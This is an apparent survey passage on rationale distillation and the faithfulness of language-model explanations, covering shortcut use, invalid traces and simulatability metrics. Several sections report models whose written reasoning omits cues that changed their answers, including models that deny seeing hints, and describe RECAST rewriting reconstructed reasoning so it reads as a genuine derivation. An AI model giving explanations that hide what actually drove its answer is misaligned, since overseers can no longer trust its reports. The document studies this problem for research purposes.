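The results are very different when rationales come before the label. Shuffling them cut GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 67.20% to 34.56%, far below the 63.11% it reached with no rationale. At test time, this student generates its own jumbled text and then chooses a label. The text affects that choice, because a student that ignored it would still have the question and should have scored about as well as one trained on labels alone.

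The size of the fall probably overstates that effect. QuaRel has two options, so guessing would give 50%, but all three students scored below that. In a related experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many words of the rationales with a mask symbol, and students trained on these often repeated the symbol until they reached the length limit. Some students trained on shuffled text may also have failed to give an answer, which counts as an error but is weak evidence of how they choose between options.

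A student can depend on the text without reasoning in the order in which it writes. In the printed example, the rationale begins "The answer is B because". A student that imitates this has picked its answer by the fourth word, before giving any reason, so it is effectively a label-first student. The teacher could write this way because it already knew the answer.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students trained the same way, except that some had teachers that had seen the answer. Those students scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Most of the drop came from rationales that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. A commonsense question may need only one association, which a student can learn from a rationale in any order. In a long calculation, the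 student must work out intermediate results before it can continue.

### When rationales lower accuracy

If a student model relies on its rationales, bad rationales should lead it to wrong answers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found that they often do. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 18 datasets, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5 before the answer. They kept only rationales that had led GPT-3.5 to the correct answer.

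Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets, and it also rose on two sets of school science questions. It fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, all of which covered the kinds of task people usually build text classifiers for, such as identifying sentiment, topic or paraphrase.

To find out why, the researchers replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm, not the extra text. They then examined 100 questions that the rationale-trained student had got wrong and the label-only student had got right. The rationale was illogical or missed the point in 75 cases and only restated the question in 23. The answer conflicted with the rationale in only 2 cases.

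These errors are better evidence that a student uses its rationales than most of the accuracy gains are. The label-only student could answer the questions, so the necessary information was available, and writing a bad reason seems to have led the other student to the wrong answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because a student could also choose a wrong answer first and then write a reason to match. Still, a developer who wants answers to depend on rationales may have to accept lower accuracy on easy tasks.

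### Calibration is a separate benefit

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence, B₁ to B_M, and compares the accuracy of each group with its average confidence:

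ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in a group, so larger groups count more. A perfect model has an error of 0, while a model that gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 70% right has an error of 0.2.

Training on labels alone usually makes a language model overconfident. Adding rationales to the training reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average calibration error was 0.122 for the untrained model, 0.506 after training on labels alone, and 0.059 after training on both labels and rationales.

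How the researchers measured confidence may account for part of the improvement in calibration. They had each student answer every question ten times with some randomness and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. A student that writes ten different rationales has more chances to reach different answers when a question is hard. The improvement also correlated closely with accuracy (0.97 across datasets), so calibration tended to get worse where rationales hurt accuracy most.

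Good calibration helps someone decide when to check an answer by hand, but it does not explain the answer. Suppose a student model labels hypotheses containing "nobody" as contradictions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on those sentences even though it is using a shortcut. A label-only classifier, which gives no reasons, can also be well calibrated.

### Wrong steps and unused steps

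Accuracy and calibration concern the answer, but other researchers have checked the rationale itself, step by step. They usually call a rationale a trace when it sets out the steps before the answer. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer. It can be valid but not faithful, or the reverse.

In one of the errors that Zhu and colleagues collected, the student probably used an invalid trace. In the question, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because somebody wakes up late, and the student has to name that person. The student wrote that Jeffrey stays up because "the other person wakes up late", and answered "Hunter". This step is wrong, because the person who wakes up late is the one who can stay up. But if the student took its answer from that step, the trace explains the mistake well.

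On the bodybuilder question, by contrast, a label-first student can answer "B" and then explain that bodybuilders are usually stronger than nerds and that strength helps in throwing. The argument is valid, but the student did not use it to choose the answer.

A program that checks the steps in a rationale measures only whether they are valid. But when the answer is right and the steps could not have led to it, the check can also provide evidence that the rationale is unfaithful.

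### Right answers after wrong steps

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, looked for such cases in question answering. They chose questions that a program can break into two steps, identifying the type of question and finding the relevant facts in the text. This let them generate some traces that were certain to be correct and others with the wrong type and facts. Every training example had the correct final answer, even when its trace was wrong. They trained two small student models on three datasets: CoTemp QA, which asks what happened at the same time as something else; MARCO QA, which contains real web searches; and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

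| Data | Student | Labels only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Wrong traces gave the best results on CoTemp QA, correct traces on MARCO QA and no traces on bAbI. Whether the steps are correct may still matter, since wrong traces lowered the Llama student's score by eight points on bAbI and five on MARCO QA. A larger Llama student, with 8 billion parameters, also did slightly worse on CoTemp QA with wrong traces than with correct ones.

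The traces the students wrote at test time are more revealing. On bAbI, the Qwen student trained on correct traces cited the right facts for only about 25% of the questions but answered 94.4% correctly, so it must have answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly after citing the wrong facts. In one CoTemp QA example, the question was where else a man had worked while employed by a university in 1965 and 1966. A student trained on wrong traces cited a job the man had held from 1957 to 1960, then correctly named a museum where he had worked from 1964 to 1975. That answer doesn't follow from the cited job, so the student must have found it some other way.

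Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a more extreme result with mazes. They trained models from scratch to find a path through a grid, and some of the models first wrote out a trace, the steps of a standard search algorithm. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on. A model trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with each maze's trace swapped for that of a different maze solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote was valid. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, did not reliably make the traces valid. For one model trained with correct traces, accuracy on the kind of maze it had trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

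### Harder problems and looser traces

Mazes are unlike the written reasons that classifiers give, and the content of a trace can matter in other tasks. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on school mathematics and found that it mattered a great deal on hard problems. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems, such as how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. Because the program specifies which quantities each step requires, it can check a trace completely. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

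Models trained only on correct traces almost always wrote valid traces on problems of familiar length. At 15 operations, 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

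Many of these models may nevertheless have calculated exactly as they wrote. On problems with 23 operations, 377 correct answers followed a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of them the error did not change the value, usually because the wrong quantity equalled the right one, and in another 119 a later step multiplied the error by zero. Such coincidences are unusually common in iGSM, where about 15% of the answers are zero. These traces are invalid but could still be faithful. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness.

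A clearer case came from a model trained on traces from unrelated problems. It correctly answered a question about the bones of a shark after writing a trace about canned peas and canned broth, which it could do because the problem was short. Models trained this way correctly answered about 82% of problems within the training range, but only 20% of those with 15 operations. A model trained without traces did better, at 88% and 25%, so the irrelevant text did not help. One explanation the researchers offer for the difference from the mazes is that longer problems need more calculations in sequence, which a model cannot complete without writing some of them down.

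Partly jumbled traces did help. When the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace were shuffled into an unreadable block, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, three times that of the model with no traces, though none of the traces this model produced passed the checker. Some of the benefit must come from the later sentences, which stayed readable, but the block still contained names and values that the model could use. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes understanding such cases by treating the words before an answer as a place where a model stores intermediate results between steps of its computation. It argues that what the words store need not match their meaning in English.

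A model's trace can leave out irrelevant steps because the traces it was trained on did. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities that a question needs, and earlier researchers took this as evidence of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated everything in the problem, the models did so too. A student model may likewise have learned to give short, relevant reasons from a teacher that wrote them.

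The change with difficulty matters most to someone reading a student's explanations. A developer might check a sample of rationales on ordinary inputs, find them sound, and then trust them on harder inputs, where correct answers no longer guarantee sound steps. The developer may not be able to tell from the tone of the text that the steps are less reliable. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the factual reliability of individual steps in medical answers before and after distillation. The student's expressions of doubt helped distinguish better from worse steps within one answer, but they did not reflect the overall change in reliability that distillation caused.

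### Traces that people like to read

Traces that improve accuracy may also be hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four student models on four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA. The first came from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model that writes long, wandering traces. The second and third were GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of R1's traces, and the fourth was the set of correct two-step traces from the earlier experiment. They also recruited 100 people, showed each person one kind of trace with five questions and answers, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

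R1's traces produced the most accurate student model in three of the four cases, while the two-step traces produced some of the least accurate. Yet readers rated R1's traces lowest. R1's traces scored 3.31 on whether the reasoning helped readers understand why the model reached its conclusion, compared with 4.86 for the two-step traces. Readers also found R1's traces much more demanding, rating them 4.65 against 2.31 for the two-step traces.

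The experiment does not show that readability itself lowers accuracy. R1's traces were much longer and came from a much stronger model, and either difference could explain why students learned more from them. The ratings measure only plausibility, since even the questions labelled "faithfulness" asked whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the text.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers train models on whatever traces make them accurate and produce explanations for users separately. This is sensible if developers want both accuracy and readable text, but the explanation would then have no more influence on the answer than a multi-task student's rationale has.

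## Why a stated rationale can miss the causes of an answer

A student's rationale can fail to match the causes of its answer for four reasons. First, the student learned to reproduce a teacher's rationales, and its training never compared them with the student's own computation. Second, the teacher may not have reached its own answers in the way its rationales describe. Third, the student may get its answer from a shortcut and write a rationale to suit it. Fourth, a rationale that did help produce the answer may omit something else that changed it. More than one of these can apply to the same answer.

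### Copying someone else's reason

Training on free-text rationales usually means predicting the next word. The student sees the input x and the first words of the teacher's rationale, and has to predict the word that follows. For a rationale of T words, r₁ to r_T, the loss is:

L_rationale = −Σ log P(r_t | x, r₁, …, r_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

Every term in the loss measures the probability the student assigns to a word the teacher wrote, so the loss does not depend on how the student reaches its label. Two students that assign the same probabilities to those words receive the same loss, even if one compares the premise with the hypothesis and the other reacts to the word "nobody".

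Training discourages the second student from reporting accurately how it chose a label. If it labels the guitar pair from the word "nobody", an accurate rationale would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'nobody'". But the rationale in the training example is "Playing guitar is making music", so the student has a higher loss if it gives more probability to the accurate rationale, and training pushes it towards the one in the example. After thousands of examples, it will write about guitars and music regardless of how it chooses its labels.

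Sometimes the rationale and the answer visibly disagree. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, examined a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 student trained on rationales from GPT-3.5, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two larger models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, judged whether each rationale supported the student's answer. With ordinary rationale training, the student's rationales supported its answers in 74% of cases on average, compared with 87% for the teacher. The student's figure is approximate, because one judge put it at 81% and the other at 68%.

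Xie and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but the judges saw only text, so it measures whether the rationale agrees with the answer. An unfaithful rationale can also agree with the answer. The researchers think many teacher rationales add nothing to the question or fail to justify the answer, so the student learns to associate questions directly with answers. A similar concern, that students ignore their rationales, motivated an earlier training method called SCOTT.

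### When the teacher's reason is a reconstruction

A teacher's text often doesn't record how the teacher reached its answer, so a student trained on it may not be imitating a method that worked. The e-SNLI workers explained labels that the researchers had given them, and GPT-3 did the same in one of Li and colleagues' procedures. Companies now often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so a developer who wants to train on it sees only the final answer.

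In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system for this situation. They first used three published methods to try to extract hidden reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard programming interface, but obtained none. In one attempt, the model generated 9,949 tokens (words or pieces of words) but returned only its final answer.

RECAST works backwards from the answer. A second model receives the question and Claude's complete answer, and writes a first-person account of solving the problem. It is told to describe which approaches "I" considered and why "I" abandoned one. If the account is shorter than Claude's answer, the system prompts the second model for omitted steps and alternatives. A third model then deletes any reference to the reconstruction, along with explicit statements of the final answer. The system adds the answer back at the end and stores the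 result as training data for a student model.

The second model never saw Claude's reasoning, so any abandoned approach it describes is a guess. Wang and colleagues call the reconstructed text a "proxy" and write that they neither need nor claim to recover the original reasoning. They ran the full procedure on a single mathematics problem, to check that its parts worked together. They did not train a student model on the output, so it is unknown how well such a student would perform or how faithful its rationales would be.

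The deletions could mislead a reader. Some of the commonsense rationales that Wadhwa and colleagues used began "The answer is B because", which showed that the answer came first. RECAST's instructions forbid such openings, so the text reads as though the derivation led to the answer, although its writer had the answer from the start. A student model trained on such text could learn to say it had rejected approaches that it never considered.

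A student's rationale may be faithful even if the teacher's was invented. The student receives only the question when it is in use, so it might reach its answer through the steps it writes. But there is less reason to expect this if the teacher never had to use its own steps to reach an answer.

### A shortcut with a suitable reason attached

Even a perfect teacher could not prevent the student from answering by a shortcut. A small calculation shows how well such a student's rationales can match its answers. For simplicity, suppose there are only two answers, "contradiction" and "not contradiction".

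Let S be +1 if the shortcut points to contradiction, as "nobody" does, and −1 if it points the other way. Let R be +1 if the student's rationale supports contradiction and −1 if it supports the other answer. The student calculates

score = 3S + R

and answers "contradiction" when the score is positive.

| Shortcut (S) | Rationale (R) | Score | Answer | Does the rationale match the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
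| +1 | +1 | 4 | Contradiction | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | Contradiction | No |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | Not contradiction | No |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | Not contradiction | Yes |

Suppose S and R agree on 950 of 1,000 test items. The rationale then matches the answer 95% of the time, even though reversing R never changes the answer. Reversing it only moves the score between 4 and 2, or between −4 and −2, so the score never crosses zero.

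On the other 50 items, the student follows the shortcut while its rationale supports the opposite answer. Take the premise "A man is asleep on an empty stage" and again the hypothesis "Nobody is making music". The shortcut still gives S = +1. If the student writes "A sleeping man is not making music", then R = −1, the score is 2, and the student answers "contradiction" despite having given a good reason against it. If its rationales support the right answer on all 50 items, it still gets all 50 wrong.

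A second student might calculate S + 3R, so that its rationale always determines its answer. The two students give identical answers on the 950 items where S and R agree and opposite answers on the 50 where they disagree. A developer whose test set contains few items where S and R disagree will hardly be able to tell the students apart. The 95% match between the first student's rationales and answers also depends on the test set. On new data where S and R agree only half the time, its rationales would match only half its answers.

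The first student's rationale has some influence. If the score is the log-odds of contradiction, a score of 4 means a probability of 98% and a score of 2 means 88%. Reversing the rationale would make the student less confident without changing its answer.

The 50 mismatches can also disappear if the student gives its label first, because it can then write a reason that fits the label. After answering "contradiction" for the sleeping man, it might write "If there is a man on stage, somebody is making music". All 1,000 rationales could then match their answers, even though the shortcut still determined every label.

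### Whether rationales reduce reliance on shortcuts

Real student models weigh many features at once, so researchers have to infer each feature's influence from the models' behaviour. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) asked whether training on human explanations makes models rely less on shortcuts. They trained T5, BART and GPT-2 models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label and then an explanation, and compared them with models trained on labels alone.

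They first searched the SNLI training data for features that correlated with a label. The word "nobody", which correlated with contradiction, was among the ten strongest. They then selected 333 "hard" test items, where such features suggested the wrong label, and 76 "easy" ones, where they suggested the right one. The hard items correspond to the 50 in the calculation.

With only 1,000 training pairs, explanations raised the larger BART student's accuracy on the hard items from 73.8% to about 75.9%, with a standard error of 0.9 points on the gain. Ross and colleagues also trained it on explanations shuffled so that they no longer matched their pairs. Accuracy on the hard items then fell by 2.5 points, though with a standard error of 1.6. This seems to be a control that *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reported not finding in earlier work on label-first students. The result suggests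 that the content of the explanations mattered, at least when data was scarce.

With more training data, up to 100,000 pairs, the effect often reversed. The smaller BART student and both GPT-2 students did worse on the hard items with explanations than without. The larger BART student did not, and within each family larger models generally gained more or lost less. Results for T5 were mixed. On commonsense questions the changes were mostly too small to distinguish from noise, perhaps because that dataset has fewer shortcuts to unlearn. The researchers found 43 correlated features in it, compared with 3,496 in SNLI.

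Someone with plenty of labelled data therefore cannot assume that adding explanations to the training data will make a small student model rely less on the word "nobody". The model may rely on it more, while also learning to write a fluent explanation for each label.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) found a similar drawback in students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained the students to answer questions about scientific papers. They then changed the fact in each paper that determined the answer, so that the paper supported a different answer, and counted how often a student that had originally been right kept its old answer. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter student on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher supplies the probabilities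 the student should have given to each next word.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's reasoning and answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

As the student became more accurate on the original papers, its answers followed the evidence less. Training on the teacher's reasoning raised accuracy by 1.2 points more than training on answers alone, but the student also kept its old answer more often. The rates of keeping an old answer cover slightly different questions for each student, since each had different questions right to begin with. The share of relevant claims in the student's responses that the papers supported also fell, from 69.8% before training to 57.0% after on-policy distillation.

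The student's shortcut here appears to be giving the answer it already favoured before it read the paper. On-policy distillation made the student keep the original answer about 5 percentage points more often where its preference for that answer before training was weakest, and about 20 points more often where it was strongest. Xu and colleagues point out that training cannot separate reading the evidence from relying on an earlier preference if each question comes with only one paper. Students using either strategy can give the same answers, as the two students in the calculation do on their 950 items.

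### Explanations that contradict each other

A shortcut may also influence which explanation a model writes. In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues studied a pipeline trained on e-SNLI in which one network wrote a free-text explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone.

The researchers searched for inputs that would make the model contradict an explanation it had already given. They took one of its explanations and wrote contrary versions, for instance by deleting "not" or by changing "X implies Y" to "X is not Y". A separate model, trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis, then used the premise and a contrary explanation to write a hypothesis that might lead the original model to give that explanation. The researchers gave the premise and new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it produced one of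 the contrary explanations word for word.

One premise described a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside". For "The guy is outside", it answered contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside". Whether snowboarding happens outside cannot depend on whether the hypothesis mentions snow. Something in the wording of the hypotheses must have led the model to give opposite explanations, and it doesn't appear in either one.

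Camburu and colleagues note that when a model's explanations contradict each other, at least one may be unfaithful, or the model may have used faulty reasoning at least once and described it accurately. The second possibility is a serious one in this pipeline because the label came from the explanation. Either way, a user who reads "Snowboarding is done outside" cannot rely on the model to apply that fact to the next case.

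Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct contradictions. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions. Because the search was deliberate, these figures do not show how often ordinary users would meet a contradiction. The researchers found none when they read the explanations for the first 50 test items. However, the search counted only exact matches, so it must have missed contradictions that were worded differently. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, a 2023 follow-up, describes a faster and more general search that finds more contradictions.

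### Influences that go unmentioned

A rationale can contribute to an answer and still omit something that changed the answer. Suppose someone adds the line "My professor thinks the answer is neutral" to the guitar pair. The student writes "The man might only be pretending to play" and answers "neutral". That sentence may well have led to the answer, but the student would not have written it without the professor's opinion, which it never mentions. Its training gave it little practice in mentioning such influences, because annotators and teachers mostly write about the content of the input.

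The best-known evidence for this comes from large language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the features. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the models as interpreting evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. Later work found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some of these models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while following one.

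The models studied in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) include three students distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far more than the students of Ross and colleagues, and they reason about many kinds of question instead of performing one task. All three write their reasoning before the answer. The researchers added one of two cues to multiple-choice questions, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option or metadata that listed that option as the answer.

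They looked only at cases where a model switched to the suggested option. They then used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the reasoning included a clear statement that the cue had influenced the answer. The table shows the share of cases with such a statement, corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. The commonsense questions are from CommonsenseQA and the science questions are from GPQA, a graduate-level test.

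| Model | Kind | Professor, commonsense | Professor, science | Metadata, commonsense | Metadata, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled student | 42% | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled student | 34% | 51% | 7% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled student | 33% | 43% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
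| QwQ-32B | Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | 42% | 41% | 72% | 33% |

The distilled models acknowledged the professor much more often than the instruction-following model did, which counts in favour of training on written reasoning. But they still usually left the professor out, and the two smaller distilled models almost never mentioned the metadata.

The distilled students' reasoning did influence their answers. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each model's answer before and after it reasoned, the distilled students had changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other models. Part of this difference arises because distilled students are bad at answering without reasoning first. On five-option commonsense questions, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 20% without reasoning, the same as guessing, and 66% with it.

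The researchers also tracked the probability of the suggested answer during the reasoning. In the two smaller distilled students, it often rose during text that never acknowledged the cue, so the text was helping to move the student towards an answer without giving the reason. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the probability was often high from the start, even when the text did acknowledge the cue.

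A model's later explanation can also omit a reason that appeared in its reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 235 billion parameters. In a task such as listing the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, some insertions gave a plausible reason for leaving out Einstein, such as the use of his name by pseudo-scientific groups. Others gave an absurd and hostile reason, such as hatred of humans.

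The models included the expected name more than 99% of the time without an insertion, but only 7% to 44% of the time with one, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. After a hostile insertion, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the inserted reason in 1% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5% and the largest Qwen model in 18%. After a plausible insertion, the figures were 14%, 35% and 71%. The other replies often gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

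The inserted sentence was visible in the original reasoning and missing only from the later explanation. This is still a warning for developers who follow Bhambri and colleagues' advice to produce explanations separately. However, these were large general-purpose models, and the inserted reasons were artificial. A small student model that always writes one sentence about a pair of sentences might behave differently.

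### When an incomplete rationale is still useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because an incomplete account may still be true. They tested general-purpose models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with hints of the same kind, and repeated some of the experiments with models of 32 and 70 billion. For the smaller models, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

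To test whether the models could mention the professor, the researchers generated 128 responses to each question. For Google's Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the two Llama models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata, or consisted of black squares beside the suggested option, generating more responses made little difference for the smaller models. Incompleteness is therefore a reasonable explanation for why some responses left out the professor, but a weaker one for why they left out the less obvious hints.

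Even the 90% figure is uncertain. Only 36% of the responses that the judging model marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and 16 attempts give more chances for such errors. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on responses that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions, but this does not establish how often the models mentioned it. A user also normally sees only one response rather than 16.

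Their causal evidence is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. This made the hinted answer more likely. The reasoning had therefore carried part of the hint's effect, and wasn't just a justification added after the model had settled on an answer.

Whether that makes the rationale a good enough explanation depends on what it leaves out. When the student calculates S + 3R, its rationale omits the shortcut, but this does little harm because a reader who knows R can predict every answer. The same omission is serious when the student calculates 3S + R, because the shortcut decides every answer even though the rationale affects the score.

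An incomplete rationale is useful if the stated reason is enough to settle the answer and the omitted influences would not change it in the cases the reader cares about. Someone collecting possible arguments for "neutral" can use "The man might only be pretending to play" without knowing about the professor, but a reader deciding whether to accept the answer needs to know that it would have been different without the professor's opinion. Incomplete rationales are even less useful to an auditor looking for bias, because people often do not write down the influences the auditor is looking for as reasons.

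## Testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

If a student's rationale determines its answer, an observer who reads the rationale should be able to predict the answer. The observer should sometimes be wrong if the answer depends instead on a shortcut, such as the word "nobody". Researchers can test this without looking inside the student by giving its explanations to an observer and counting how many of its answers the observer predicts correctly.

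### The basic procedure

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes the task as forward simulation. A person sees an input and an explanation and has to name the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A score on this task means little by itself, because many inputs are easy. Anyone can guess that a competent student will label the guitar pair "contradiction". Researchers therefore run the test with and without the explanation, and Wiegreffe and colleagues define simulatability as the difference:

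gain = accuracy from the input and the explanation − accuracy from the input alone

The observer can be a person or a model. People are slow and expensive, so many studies of rationales use a second language model, which learns from examples to predict the answers of the model being explained.

The observer should predict the student's answer, but some studies score it against the correct label instead. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this because they had added noise to their models, which made the models' answers too erratic to predict. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) follows their approach and reports that machine-written rationales cut accuracy on commonsense questions from 57.0% to about 44%. That is a poor result for anyone who wants help answering the questions, but scoring against correct labels penalises a student that accurately explains a mistake, because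 its explanation leads the observer to the student's wrong answer.

### Correcting for explanations that give the answer away

Most human explanations reveal the label, and models trained on them learn to do the same. When an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, the raw gain in accuracy therefore combines the effect of the reasoning with the effect of the revealed label.

Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to separate the two. Their observer makes three predictions for each item, one from the input x, one from the rationale r, and one from both. If it can name the student's answer ŷ from the rationale alone, the item counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items:

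G = average of ( 1[ŷ | x, r] − 1[ŷ | x] ) over the items in the group

LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking)

Here 1[ŷ | x, r] is 1 if the observer predicts the student's answer from the input and the rationale, and 0 if it doesn't. The term 1[ŷ | x] is defined the same way, except that the observer sees only the input.

Take an invented case of 100 items, 80 of which have leaking explanations.

| Group | Items | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
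|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 68 (85%) | 78 (97.5%) | +12.5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 11 (55%) | 8 (40%) | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 79 (79%) | 86 (86%) | +7 points |

The raw gain of 7 points suggests that the explanations help, but LAS is (12.5 − 15) / 2 = −1.25, because the explanations misled the observer when they did not give the answer away. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, and the non-leaking group is a quarter the size of the leaking one, so each non-leaking item counts four times as much as a leaking item.

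Under this definition of leaking, an item can count as non-leaking even when its rationale points plainly to a label. If the student labels the guitar pair "neutral" but writes "Playing guitar is making music", the observer will guess "contradiction" from the rationale. That guess does not match the student's label, so the item counts as non-leaking. The non-leaking group therefore includes the cases in which a student's rationale and answer disagree, and LAS weights those cases heavily.

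LAS limits the influence of leakage but does not remove it. In the invented case, the leaking items still contribute +12.5, all of which could come from the leak. *RORA* (2024) criticises LAS and similar scores for this reason, arguing that a rationale which restates or paraphrases the label raises the observer's accuracy without explaining anything. Its method looks for the leaking words and trains an observer that does not depend on them. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that the averaging may fail when leakage is heavy. In e-SNLI, 97% of the human explanations leak the label, so about 300 of the 9,824 test pairs would determine half of the score.

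### Scores for different designs

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare four designs. They trained T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, on human explanations for SNLI and CommonsenseQA, and used another T5-Base as the observer. In the two multi-task designs, one model produces the label and the explanation in separate runs. In the two serial designs, one model writes explanations and a second reads them with the input before answering. In the better serial design, the first model writes an explanation supporting each possible answer, and the second scores each answer with its explanation.

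| Explanations | Observer accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | Observer accuracy, CommonsenseQA | LAS, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| Multi-task, written from the input alone | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Multi-task, written from the input and the label | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Serial, one explanation | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
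| Serial, one explanation per answer | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The observer's accuracy alone would have been misleading. On CommonsenseQA, the observer was most accurate with explanations from the multi-task model that wrote them from the input and the label, but that model's LAS was slightly negative. The best serial model had LAS scores close to those of the human explanations. Its score of 6.74 on SNLI has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is too large to conclude that its explanations were better than the human ones.

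The design with the same structure as Hsieh and colleagues' multi-task student scored lowest. Hase and colleagues traced the low scores to the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the observer. One would expect this from a model whose training does nothing to keep its explanation and answer in agreement.

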